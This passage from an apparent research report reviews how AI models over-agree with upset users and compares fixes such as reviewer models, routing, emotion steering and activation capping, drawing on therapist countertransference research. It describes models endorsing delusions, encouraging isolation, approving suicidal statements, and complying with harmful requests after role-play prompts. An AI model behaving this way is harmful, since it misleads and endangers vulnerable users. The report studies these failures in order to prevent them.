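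The calm versions would show whether the model can predict how a user's sadness changes its behavior. It might correctly predict that it over-agrees in 30% of replies to sad users but fail to predict that the rate is only 10% for calm ones. The tester should also ask the model to predict the behavior of AI assistants in general, and use other models' measured rates as another prediction to compare against. The model's predictions about itself would suggest specific self-knowledge only if they were more accurate than all of these.

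Even if a model could accurately predict how it responds to single messages, this would save little work, because the tester could run the model and count the responses that show a given tendency. Accurate predictions would be more useful for conversations that take a lot of work to simulate, such as a month of nightly messages about a marriage. But the failure to predict long replies suggests that predictions would be least reliable for these conversations.

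## What helps therapists manage countertransference

A therapist can notice a reaction and still act on it. The therapist in the 1998 interviews who was about to get married encouraged her client to stay with her husband, even though she may have known that her own wedding was on her mind. Countertransference management means noticing such reactions and keeping them from harming the therapy. Researchers have studied which abilities it requires and, less thoroughly, how therapists can acquire them.

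### The five abilities

In 1991 Van Wagoner, Gelso, Hayes and Diemer proposed that managing countertransference depends on five abilities. The table defines each one and gives an invented example of what the engaged therapist might have done.

| Ability | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insight | knowing one's own feelings, motives and history | notices that she wants this marriage to last partly because she is about to marry |
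| Self-integration | having a stable identity and separating one's own needs from the client's | can accept that the client may divorce without taking it as a bad omen |
| Empathy | feeling and understanding the client's experience from the client's point of view | asks what the fights at home are like before suggesting better communication |
| Anxiety management | tolerating anxiety without letting it dictate what to do | lets the client keep talking about divorce, although the subject makes her uneasy |
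| Conceptualizing ability | using theory to understand the client and the therapy relationship | considers whether the client is asking her for permission to stay, and whether she keeps giving it |

The researchers turned these abilities into the Countertransference Factors Inventory, a list of 50 statements about a therapist. Its scores distinguished therapists their peers considered excellent from those they considered average. But Dadlani explains that many of the statements described general character, such as "tends not to be troubled by anxiety." That quality often accompanies good countertransference management but isn't the same thing, since a therapist who is calm in daily life may still panic when a client sobs. A 1997 revision cut the list to 40 statements, which described the therapist's behavior with clients instead.

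Two statements in the revised inventory are especially relevant to excessive agreement. The first is about whether the therapist can manage a need for clients' approval. *Therapist Mindfulness and Effective Therapeutic Relating* (Sampe, 2019) cites two studies from the 1960s in which therapists with strong needs to win approval or to nurture were more avoidant with clients. The second describes a therapist who empathizes so much that the client can't grow, and agreeing with this statement counts against the therapist. Empathy in this inventory therefore includes the ability to step back out of the client's point of view.

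Pérez-Rojas, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *The development and initial validation of the countertransference management scale*, shortened the measure to 22 items that describe what a therapist does during sessions. In ratings from 286 supervisors, the five abilities formed two related groups, "Understanding Self and Client" and "Self-Integration and Regulation." Supervisors therefore seem to distinguish a therapist's understanding of what is happening from the ability to stay steady, but they may not reliably tell all five abilities apart.

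### How strongly management is related to outcome

*Managing Countertransference* (Hayes, Gelso and colleagues, 2019) reports three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies and were first published in 2018. The table gives the average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

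| Relationship | Studies | Participants | Correlation | Interval | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions and outcome | 14 | 973 | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 | 2.6% |
| Management and reactions | 13 | 1,065 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.10 | 7.3% |
| Management and outcome | 9 | 392 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.60 | 15.2% |

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 between countertransference management and client outcome means that about 63% of clients whose therapists are above the median at management have above-median outcomes, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. For therapists with fewer countertransference reactions than the median, the figure is only about 55%. The interval for the correlation between management and outcome is very wide, corresponding to between 3% and 36% of the variation.

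The three correlations don't fit the simplest explanation, which is that good management improves therapy by reducing countertransference reactions. If that were the only way it helped, we would expect the correlation between management and outcome to be about

(−0.27) × (−0.16) = 0.04

The measured correlation is nine times the expected figure. Errors in measuring reactions would make the expected figure too low, but probably not by that much. Therapists who manage countertransference well may have other strengths, or they may make better use of the reactions they do have. *Countertransference Awareness and Treatment Outcome* (Abargil and Tishby, 2022) summarizes earlier research as finding that management leads to better outcomes but doesn't reduce the number of reactions. The second meta-analysis, however, found that better management was modestly associated with fewer reactions.

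The estimates have also changed as studies have accumulated. A 2011 meta-analysis by part of the same team found a correlation of 0.56 between management and outcome, which would account for 31% of the variation, about twice the later figure. The correlation between management and reactions, by contrast, became stronger, going from −0.14 to −0.27.

### Why the correlations may mislead

None of these correlations shows that better management causes better outcomes. A cooperative client who is already improving makes it easier for a therapist to stay calm and perceptive, so the client could be responsible for both the high management score and the good outcome. Hill and Castonguay (2017) point out in *Therapist Effects* that simple correlations can't separate the therapist's contribution from the client's.

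They also report that differences between therapists account for about 5% to 8% of the variation in how much clients improve. This makes the 15.2% figure suspicious. If management is a stable quality of the therapist, and good managers don't get easier clients, it can't account for more of the variation than all differences between therapists combined. The correlation could then be at most the square root of 0.08, or about 0.28. That is within the interval in the table, so the results are compatible, but it suggests that part of the average correlation comes from clients or raters. The comparison is approximate because most research on therapist differences uses clients' own reports of their symptoms, while some management studies used ratings by therapists and supervisors.

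In a 2002 study of 32 trainees, supervisors rated both how well the trainees managed countertransference and how well the therapy turned out. This is a particular concern because a supervisor's general opinion of a trainee can influence every rating, which is known as the halo effect. The trainees also rated outcomes higher when their supervisors thought they managed countertransference well. This is somewhat better evidence because the ratings came from different people, but trainees and supervisors usually discuss their cases, so their opinions may not have been independent.

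The wording of the scales may add to the problem. Hill and Castonguay observe that ratings of whether a therapist acted appropriately tend to predict outcome better than plain descriptions of what the therapist did. This is partly because good therapists do different things at different times, but a rater may also judge a response appropriate because the client seems to be doing well. One item in the revised inventory, for example, covers whether the therapist steps back from a client's emotions "at the appropriate times." The same problem could affect a model judge rating whether a reply handled distress "appropriately."

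The nine studies of management and outcome averaged 44 participants each. With that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the published correlations will be too high on average. In all three meta-analyses, the results also varied more from study to study than chance would explain.

Some of that variation may be real. Dadlani describes a 1997 study in which therapists' avoidance was related to worse results in eight unsuccessful therapies but not in twelve successful ones. The researchers suggested that a strong relationship with the client might make up for the avoidance. In the same study, only two of the five abilities, empathy and self-integration, were associated with less avoidance.

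### Practices that might improve management

In **supervision**, a more experienced therapist reviews a trainee's work. In a typical case that Sank and Prout described in 1978, a student therapist was treating a woman whose adolescent children kept demanding money and attention. The student saw the client as blameless and resisted her supervisor's suggestion that the client was partly encouraging the children. The student's resistance made more sense once she had explored her history with rebellious older brothers, who had made her parents miserable. The supervisor didn't share the student's reasons for accepting the client's story, and so could question it.

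In *Therapists’ perceptions of alliance barriers in the parent–therapist relationship*, an interview study about work with traumatized children and their parents, some therapists named supervision and training as ways to become more self-aware. But interviews can't establish whether supervision changes what therapists do with clients.

Some training programs require students to have **personal therapy**. Supporters argue that it makes future therapists more self-aware and more effective. The evidence is inconclusive and comes largely from small interview studies, which record what therapists believe they gained. To find out whether personal therapy changes how therapists behave, researchers would have to compare sessions led by students who had it with sessions led by similar students who didn't.

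**Meditation** has somewhat better evidence. Sampe had 77 trainees rate their own mindfulness (attention to present experience without judging it), while their supervisors rated how well they managed countertransference. The more mindful trainees got higher ratings, and this relationship was stronger among those with more meditation experience. Because the two ratings came from different people, a trainee's flattering self-image alone couldn't produce the result. The finding also agreed with earlier research, including a 2013 study of 100 trainees by Fatter and Hayes.

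However, Sampe didn't assign anyone to meditate, and people who take up meditation and keep at it may have been calmer to begin with. Sampe had also expected mindful trainees to have better relationships with clients because they managed countertransference better, but the data didn't support this explanation.

Cartwright, George and Cowie (2016), in *Reflective Practice strategies for clinical psychology students*, evaluated **structured training** at five universities in New Zealand. Sixty-one students attended a workshop of one or two days, which had four steps:

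1. Students described a time when they had felt too protective of a client and a time when they had felt critical or withdrawn.
2. They considered how much of a reaction came from the client and how much from themselves. Most people would be annoyed by a client who is always late, for example, but a therapist may also be unusually sensitive to lateness.
3. They used the client's past relationships to explain the reaction. A client who sees herself as helpless may treat the therapist as someone who can fix everything, and the therapist may start behaving like a parent.
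4. They practiced noticing this shift during a session, calming themselves with a breathing technique, and reminding themselves of what the client had been through.

The workshop also taught students that some feelings are not countertransference at all, such as sadness when a client talks about grief.

Two to three weeks later, 49 of the 54 students who filled in an anonymous questionnaire said they now noticed their reactions more often. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group and nobody observed the students with clients. Cartwright developed the method and taught the workshops, which may have led students to answer more generously.

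An earlier version of the training had a similar result. In *A Pilot Study of a Method for Teaching Clinical Psychology Trainees* (2015), 55 trainees answered questions before the training and only 40 answered afterward. Most of the 40 said they had become more aware of countertransference or better at explaining it, but they were less confident about managing it. In *Transference focused psychotherapy aid learning psychodynamic psychotherapy*, trainees who learned a specialized therapy also found the course helpful but still had difficulties with countertransference at the end. Recognizing a reaction may be easier to teach than responding well to it. A randomized trial of countertransference training with recorded sessions could test this, but none seems to have been published.

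Finally, a therapist can **disclose** a reaction to the client, for instance by saying, "I notice that I keep trying to reassure you, and I wonder if I've been cutting you off." Clinicians disagree about whether this repairs a mistake or burdens the client with the therapist's problems. Disclosure can itself count as countertransference, since the behavior inventory that supervisors use has an item for too much self-disclosure. Hill and Castonguay conclude that the type, timing, quality and context of disclosure matter more than its frequency, so teaching therapists to disclose more would not be enough, and a study that only counted disclosures could miss their benefits and harms.

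### Awareness with and without a theory

Most of these practices are meant to make therapists more aware of their reactions, but the evidence is mixed on whether awareness is enough.

Abargil and Tishby interviewed 19 therapists about their reactions to 29 patients, each of whom had 16 sessions of therapy. When the researchers defined countertransference broadly, as the therapist's relationship with the patient, the therapist's awareness affected how countertransference was related to outcome on ten measures. When they counted only reactions that repeated the therapist's conflicts with important people in their own life, awareness affected this relationship on three measures. Testing many measures with so few patients makes chance findings likely. *Changes in Countertransference and Changes in Patient Working Alliance and Outcome* (Abargil and Tishby, 2024) reports that, across 41 treatments,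 changes in awareness affected how therapists' wishes for the relationship were related to changes in patients' symptoms. Neither study trained therapists to be more aware, so something else about the more aware therapists could explain the results.

Other small studies had mixed results. In Dadlani's study of eight trainees, clients of the four with more self-insight rated the working alliance as stronger (62.5 versus 59.5), even though those four showed slightly more countertransference behavior. But the difference in ratings was well within chance, and the alliance scale had an internal consistency of only 0.20 in this sample. *Why Are Some Therapists More Effective Than Others*, a thesis of 18 therapists, found no relationship between how much therapists said they reflected on themselves and how well their patients did.

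A therapist may also need to know where a reaction comes from. *Countertransference types and their relation to rupture and repair* examined whether therapists repeated patterns from their relationships with their parents when they described their clients. If the therapist was repeating something good from childhood, positive patterns predicted that therapist and client would resolve ruptures, or breakdowns in their relationship. But if the therapist was trying to make up for a bad relationship with a parent, positive patterns predicted more ruptures. Therapists who noticed only their warmth toward a client would miss this difference.

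In 1987 Robbins and Jolkovski tested whether awareness of a reaction to a client helps a therapist more when the therapist also has a theory for understanding it. Fifty-eight doctoral students filled in questionnaires about both and then responded to recordings of an actress playing a client. Students who were more aware of their feelings withdrew less from the client. Relying on theory made no difference on average, but it was associated with more withdrawal among students with low awareness and less among those with moderate or high awareness.

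Latts and Gelso (1995), in *Countertransference Behavior and Management with Survivors of Sexual Assault*, found the same pattern. Forty-seven trainees completed similar questionnaires and, a week later, responded at six points to a film of an actress playing a survivor of date rape. Trainees with a strong theory avoided the client's feelings the least of any group when their awareness was high, and the most when it was low. According to Sampe, the 1995 study of counselors' reactions to a filmed lesbian client also found that theory without self-insight predicted avoidance. But the counselors' overall management scores in that study had no significant relationship with avoidance, so a total score can hide how the five abilities interact.

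This is an interaction, like the one between counselors' homophobia and the client's sexual orientation:

avoidance = a + b·A + c·T + d·(A × T)

where A is awareness and T is use of theory. One more point of theory changes avoidance by c + d·A. Suppose c is 6 and d is −2, to use invented numbers. For a trainee with an awareness of 1, each point of theory adds 4 points of avoidance. With an awareness of 5, it removes 4 points, and at 3 it makes no difference. Teaching more theory to everyone would then help some trainees and make others worse.

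One plausible reason is that theory gives an unaware therapist a respectable way to avoid a feeling. A trainee who doesn't realize they are frightened by a client's account of an assault can start explaining trauma instead of listening. With more awareness, the trainee could use the same theory to work out why the account is frightening and what the client needs.

These experiments have serious limits. The participants were trainees responding to recordings, and nobody assigned them to become more aware or learn more theory. Robbins and Jolkovski also thought their measure of theory was too broad, because it reflected how sophisticated a student's ideas about people were rather than whether the student used those ideas to understand reactions.

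The largest gap for work on sycophancy is that the experiments measured withdrawal and avoidance, so they don't show whether awareness and theory together would reduce excessive agreement.

A developer could test this in a model by comparing four sets of instructions: one with no guidance, one that describes the model's tendency to agree with upset users, one that explains how to work out what a user's situation calls for, and one with both kinds of guidance. The developer would measure how often the model gives unwarranted endorsements under each set. If models behave like the trainees, the combined guidance will work best, and the instructions that only explain how to work out what the situation calls for will do worse than no guidance.

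## Correcting a model during the conversation

Instructions like these change only the text a model reads. A developer can also have software check each reply before the user sees it, send the conversation to another model, or change the model's activations while it writes. None of these methods alters the model's weights, but changing activations requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a large laboratory usually doesn't have.

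### Instructions and tools

*Move by Move* compared two ways of telling models about its ten therapist moves. In one, the system prompt listed and described the moves. In the other, each move was a tool (a named function the model can call), and the model had to call at least one before every reply. The table shows how much each model's use of the moves differed from the clinicians', in percentage points per move.

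| Model | No list | List in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

The tools nearly halved the average gap, while the list did little. About two thirds of the total improvement came from GPT, so a developer using Claude should expect much less. Tools may work better because the model has to choose a move before it writes, whereas it can ignore a list. Researchers could test this by having a model write down its chosen move without calling a tool.

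The paper also reports that tools raised agreement with the clinician's actual move by 7 to 9 percentage points. The researchers generated up to four replies for each turn and counted a success if at least one matched. With four replies, tools raised the success rate from 55% to 63%. When the researchers accepted any move that at least one of the five psychologists had marked, the rate rose from 66% to 73%. A user gets only one reply, and success rates for single replies were up to 15 points lower, although tools raised those too.

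The benefit was much smaller when the models led whole sessions with a simulated patient. Questions fell only from 46.0% of turns to 43.2%, compared with 64.4% to 44.1% when the models continued real sessions. The tools also didn't make the models challenge patients more, as the rate stayed at 5.0% in the real sessions and fell from 5.4% to 4.0% in the simulated ones. That drop may mean nothing, because the psychologists agreed poorly on what counts as a challenge, but the results show no sign that the tools reduce sycophancy. The study also excluded crises.

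Reminding the model of its role as an assistant is simpler still, and this largely restored the models' usual manner in the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho*. Compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary, didn't reliably restore it, so a developer can't assume that summarizing a conversation that has gone wrong will correct the model. But the study measured the assistant's manner in coding sessions, and a model can recover its usual manner and still agree too readily.

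The content of the instructions also matters. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), researchers steered models toward harmful conversations and used their replies to develop a protective system prompt, which countered the harm better than generic prompts did. But they tested the prompt on the same kind of steered model, so it may help less with a model whose faults come from ordinary training.

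### Reviewing a draft before the user sees it

Software can review a model's reply before the user reads it, using either the same model with new instructions or a second model. This is earlier than in human supervision, where a supervisor usually reviews a trainee's session afterward.

A model that reviews its own draft still has the disposition that caused the problem, so it may consider too much agreement normal. But Li and colleagues found that models often criticize a stranger's behavior and leave the criticism out when the same behavior is the user's. So before the model replies to the woman whose husband reads her messages, a developer could have it comment on her account as if a stranger had written it. If that comment mentioned the word "again" and the draft didn't, the software would have the model revise the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would roughly double the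 cost of each reply.

*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used a second set of instructions for the reviewer. One agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, drafted replies in the style of motivational interviewing. A judge scored each draft with a rubric that supervisors use for this kind of therapy, then either allowed it or sent it back with comments. The clients were simulated.

The researchers report the improvements as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The ratio of reflections to questions improved by 0.94 and the quality of the relationship by 0.47. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reviewed conversation had a better ratio than about 83% of the unreviewed ones and a better relationship score than about 68%.

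However, the judge revised the drafts using the same rubric that the researchers used to score the results. Scores could rise because the replies fit the rubric better, whether or not they would help a client more. Experts who read the conversations also saw improvements, which is somewhat reassuring. The rubric could also make sycophancy harder to correct, because it lists persuading and confronting the client as faults. A judge that follows it might send back for revision a reply that plainly tells a user their belief is false.

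*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reviewer called SHIELD that adds a warning instead of asking for a new draft. The researchers gave 100 prompts to five models. Most of the prompts were about companionship, and many were designed to elicit a bad reply, such as encouraging the user to withdraw from other people. One of the researchers, who had experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 replies (12.9%) concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of the concerning replies and 22 of the acceptable ones.

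The paper reports that SHIELD reduced concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. The second figure counts only the 26 concerning replies that SHIELD missed. It excludes the 38 that SHIELD flagged, although in this design the user still receives those replies with a warning attached. The study didn't test whether users heed the warnings.

About 63% of SHIELD's warnings were correct, but that share would fall to about 19% if only 2% of replies were concerning and the error rates stayed the same. The most detailed version of the instructions left 5.2% of replies concerning and unflagged, while the shortest left 9.0% but interrupted good replies about half as often.

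Revision can also damage a good draft. The best figures come from a task with checkable answers, in which a reviewer examined a simulated client's answers to questions about a software project. *SWE-Clar* (2026) reports that, of 561 answers the reviewer sent back, 46.0% went from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong. Another 43.7% were right both before and after, so nearly half of the answers sent back were already correct. Rewriting a correct answer about software does little harm if it stays correct, but rewriting a good reply to a grieving user could make it colder without making anything in it false, and a check for errors wouldn't detect that.

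A reviewer that makes small edits may therefore be safer than one that asks for a new reply. Pulipaka and colleagues judged that removing a single clause would fix about two thirds of the sycophantic failures they found. *PsyProbe* (2026) describes a counseling system with a similar restriction. A critic checks whether the draft fits the conversation and whether it repeats earlier replies, and another component then keeps, adds or removes a question. Removing a question is probably more useful than adding one, given how often the models in *Move by Move* asked them.

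### Sending the conversation to another model

Routing moves a conversation to a different model when software detects a sensitive subject. No published study seems to have measured how much this helps upset users, but *DelusionEval* tested something similar by having models continue transcripts that other chatbots had begun. The rate of delusional behavior was 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, which gives a rough idea of what routing could achieve.

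If the first model's rate is a, the second model's rate is b, and the detector catches a share s of the conversations that need to move, the rate after routing is

s·b + (1 − s)·a

With a detector that catches 59%, as SHIELD did on its own test, the rate would be 0.59 × 15.6 + 0.41 × 50.3, or about 30%. Conversations the detector misses account for more than two thirds of that, so a better detector would help more than a better second model.

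The developer also has to test the second model on transcripts written with other models. In the conversations with "Lee," a long delusional history made Claude Opus 4.5 more cautious but made Gemini 3 Pro riskier, so a model that does well in new conversations could be a poor choice to take over an old one. The user may also notice the switch. Someone who has just described a trauma and gets a reply in a different voice might feel rejected, or might open a new chat, where the detector has to start again.

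### Steering away from warmth

Steering intervenes more directly by changing the activations from which the model computes its words. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors they had derived from short stories. In their test of sycophancy, a user criticized Claude's earlier replies, and Claude could keep its position or give in. Adding the "happy," "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting any of the three made it less sycophantic but harsher, meaning it criticized users unnecessarily.

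In one example, a user says they painted a flood six months before it happened and a person before meeting them. They believe their paintings predict the future and are now scared to paint disasters. The researchers compared four replies, using vectors one tenth as long as the average activation at the same layer.

| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| None | says this is probably coincidence, asks about paintings that didn't come true, suggests a sealed and dated test, and acknowledges the fear |
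| "Loving" added | calls the ability a "profound gift" and suggests painting joy and healing |
| "Loving" subtracted | gives much the same arguments more bluntly and leaves out the fear |
| "Calm" subtracted | swears, tells the user they are having a mental breakdown, and demands that they see a psychiatrist immediately |

Adding "loving" clearly distorted the reply, which endorsed a belief that was frightening the user. Subtracting it didn't improve on the original reply, which had already rejected the belief kindly. The subtraction mainly removed the acknowledgment that the user's fear was real and worth talking to someone about. Sofroniew and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.5 was rarely very sycophantic on these tests, so a developer who subtracted "loving" from every conversation would often remove warmth from replies that were already fine.

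Subtracting the "calm" direction made Claude write an alarmed and insulting reply to someone who was already scared. A developer might reasonably have expected it to make Claude more alert to a problem, which is a reason not to choose a direction by its name. The tradeoff between sycophancy and harshness may also be weaker or stronger in other models, so it is worth measuring both in each model.

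Steering can greatly reduce deference in smaller models. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested whether models defer to an authority's claim, and found less sycophancy after steering in all 30 combinations of model and test. In one of them, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. Several models ended up at about 25% regardless of their starting rates. The paper interprets this as a shared internal state in which deference is largely suppressed. The 25% may also be the rate at which these models give the authority's answer for reasons other than deference, such as not knowing the right one.

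A developer may not need a direction designed for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used directions for critical roles, which researchers had made for other purposes, and reduced sycophancy in two models about as well as a direction designed for it. At high strengths, some of Qwen's answers deteriorated, and the score no longer measured sycophancy alone.

That study tested the model with a forced choice between given answers, which can be misleading. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that steering can push a model toward the letter A or B itself, regardless of the answer's content. If the agreeable answer has that letter more often, steering changes the sycophancy score without changing the model's tendency to agree. When the researchers steered only the model's own turn, the push toward a letter disappeared. A small effect on sycophancy remained in two of the three models,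 and the third showed no effect in the expected direction. Written replies are a better test, and they are also what users read.

Timing can matter too. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that, for models acting as software agents, steering at its best setting worked better than a one-line reminder, but it had to be applied within a window that the developer knew in advance. Gentle steering had little effect. Steering in late layers had almost none, because earlier layers had already determined the model's action. The researchers chose the reminder for actual use. No similar comparison seems to exist for emotional conversations, where the right moment to intervene would probably be even harder to predict.

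### Activation capping, step by step

Ordinary steering changes every token by the same amount, including those in replies that need no correction. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed for the Assistant Axis, changes activations only when their projection leaves a set range. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations h with

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose the projection h·v is 2 and the floor τ is 5.

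1. The projection minus the floor is 2 − 5 = −3.
2. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3.
3. Subtracting −3v from h is the same as adding 3v.
4. Because v has length 1, this raises the projection by 3, to exactly 5.

If the projection had been 6, the difference would have been 1. The smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, so nothing would have changed. Ordinary steering that added 3v would also have raised a projection of 2 to 5, but it would have raised a projection of 6 to 9.

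Capping changes only the part of the activations along v. In an example with two numbers instead of thousands, v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), so the projection of h onto v is 2. Capping changes h to (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. In the direction at right angles to v, (−0.8, 0.6), the projection is −1 both before and after. Capping therefore doesn't change, at that layer, the information about the user's situation that the model stores in other directions, but it can still affect how later layers use that information.

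The name is a little confusing because "capping" here sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the method to stop models from cheating on tasks, calls a minimum a floor and a maximum a cap. A maximum is the natural choice for a trait the developer wants less of, such as excessive validation. The developer sets one by replacing min with max in the formula.

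Setting a maximum along a direction works only if the direction distinguishes distorted replies from replies about sad subjects. Otherwise, the maximum would change undistorted replies to upset users and leave distorted replies to calm users unchanged.

### Setting the floor and measuring the cost

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues used the projections of about 912,000 replies from their earlier experiments, in which the models had answered questions as themselves or in a role. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. Changing a single layer wasn't enough. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers (56 to 71).

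According to the paper, the 25th percentile is also about where the average ordinary assistant reply falls. This is surprising, since most of the 912,000 replies were role-play and should have been further from the assistant end. Anyone repeating the method should measure where their own model's ordinary replies fall instead of copying the percentile. If the floor is at the ordinary average, roughly half of ordinary replies start below it, and capping changes many replies that haven't drifted.

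It is therefore important to know whether capping harms ordinary performance. The researchers tested this with 541 problems on following instructions (IFEval), 1,400 on general knowledge (MMLU Pro), 1,000 in mathematics (GSM8k) and 171 on emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills." They report no loss of performance with the best settings, and slight improvements in some scores with some settings.

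This is encouraging, but EQ-Bench measures how well models judge the strength of characters' emotions in a dialogue. A model can recognize an emotion and still respond coldly to a user who feels it. With only 171 problems, the test could also miss a small loss. And the researchers chose their settings by adding up the changes on all four benchmarks, so in principle a gain in mathematics could have offset a loss in emotional intelligence.

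The main benefit they report is a drop of nearly 60% in harmful replies. They measured this on 1,100 prompts, each an instruction to play a character likely to comply, followed by a harmful request. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would leave about 26% to 35% of them succeeding. The researchers seem to have used the same prompts to choose the settings and to report the result, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

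Giving a model a villainous role means instructing it outright to stop being the assistant, so capping, which keeps the model close to the assistant, has an obvious way to help. A conversation with someone in distress is very different, so the 60% figure can't be used to predict how much capping would reduce bad replies to upset users.

### The replayed conversations

The evidence for emotional conversations consists of three case studies. In each one, the researchers took a conversation that had gone wrong and sent the same user messages again with capping on.

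In the first conversation, a user became convinced they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness with Qwen. They mentioned their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen eventually told them, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously, didn't reinforce the user's beliefs, and encouraged healthier behavior.

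In the second conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. The user withdrew further and proposed cutting themselves off from everyone. Without capping, Qwen supported the idea, offered itself as their only companion, and missed a possible reference to suicide. With capping, it still comforted the user but suggested contact with other people.

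In the third, a user grew attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else, and finally said they wanted to leave the world behind. Without capping, Llama responded approvingly. With capping, it had already suggested that the user spend time with other people, and it identified the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress.

All three changes are clearly improvements. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible. The two isolation cases suggest that capping doesn't have to remove warmth. But three conversations chosen because they went badly can't show how often capping helps, or how often it worsens a conversation that was going well.

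Replaying is also limited because the user's later messages were written in response to the uncapped model. A real user whose chatbot kept suggesting they turn to other people might have become angry, left, or become less isolated, and any of these would have changed the conversation. The researchers found that keeping the user's messages fixed didn't seriously disrupt the flow. This shows that the conversations remained readable, but not that a person would have continued in the same way.

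Capping was also on from the beginning, so the last replies followed a transcript of better replies, which might have been enough to keep the last ones from going wrong. A tester could check this by using the original bad transcript and turning capping on only for the last reply. This would also be closer to how a developer might use capping, in response to an alarm. Comparing capping with a simple reminder would show whether the extra access to the model's internals is worth having, which the case studies don't address.

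### What later work adds

No one seems to have independently replicated capping in emotional conversations yet. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) is a demonstration that lets anyone talk to ordinary and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. It includes prepared examples on isolation and sycophancy, but these have the same selection problem as the case studies.

The adaptation to cheating applies the method to another kind of fault and describes a tradeoff between stronger effects and a larger "footprint," meaning more changes to the model's activations. A developer working on emotional conversations would face the same tradeoff, and also the problem that the best floor for a crisis may be too strict for someone who wants help writing a sad poem.

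*Many Are My Names* reports features (patterns in the activations) that were almost inactive in ordinary assistant replies but still moved the model between acting as an assistant and role-playing when researchers steered with them. So even if steering with a feature corrects a fault, that does not show that the feature caused it.

A more basic limitation is that capping keeps the model near the default assistant's behavior, so it won't remove excessive agreement if that is part of the default. The reply that praises the woman for seeing her own part in the fight might be well above the floor, and capping would then leave it unchanged. Capping is better suited to correcting the promise of eternal companionship than the offer to draft her apology.

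### What to check afterwards

A correction can reduce one fault by turning it into another. Suppose a tester sends a model 400 messages from upset users before and after a correction. Each message contains a doubtful claim that a good reply would question. The table gives invented percentages.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the claim kindly | 45 | 50 |
| Endorses the claim | 30 | 10 |
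| Avoids the issue | 20 | 28 |
| Questions the claim harshly | 5 | 12 |

Endorsements fell by 20 points, or two thirds, but good replies rose by only 5 points. Evasive replies rose by 8 points and harsh replies by 7, so reporting endorsements alone would overstate the improvement. If the two sets of replies were independent, the 95% margin of error for the change in good replies would be about 7 points, so the correction might not have increased good replies at all.

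Harshness needs its own score because Sofroniew and colleagues found that subtracting warm emotions made the model harsher. Missed warmth needs a separate score because a reply can be polite and still ignore what the user is going through, as when Claude left out the painter's fear. A tester could ask raters whether the reply acknowledges the feeling the user described, rather than whether it is "empathetic."

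Accuracy needs checking too, with factual questions from calm users and with messages in which the user is right, since a model steered toward criticism may start to dispute true claims. The tests before and after the correction should run the model on the same software. Lu and colleagues found that one program for running their models gave benchmark scores 2–3% lower than another, a difference that could hide a small drop in scores caused by capping or be mistaken for one.

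A correction may also replace one kind of harm with another that the tester wasn't measuring. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scores conversations on 13 dimensions relevant to mental health, including sycophancy, reinforcement of beliefs and enabling risky actions. One underlying pattern accounted for 62.4% of the variation, so most of the risks tended to rise and fall together. An overall score would therefore usually detect a general improvement. The rest of the variation depended partly on the user. For instance, when depressed users sought glorification, conversations shifted toward enabling self-harm. A developer who reduced sycophancy for the average user would need separate results for these users to know whether the correction protected them.

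## Changing a model's dispositions through training

Training changes a model's weights, so it affects every conversation without requiring software to monitor for problems. It can remove a disposition that steering and reminders only suppress. But models also acquire such dispositions through training, and a single update can make an existing one much worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

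On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). Late on April 27, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

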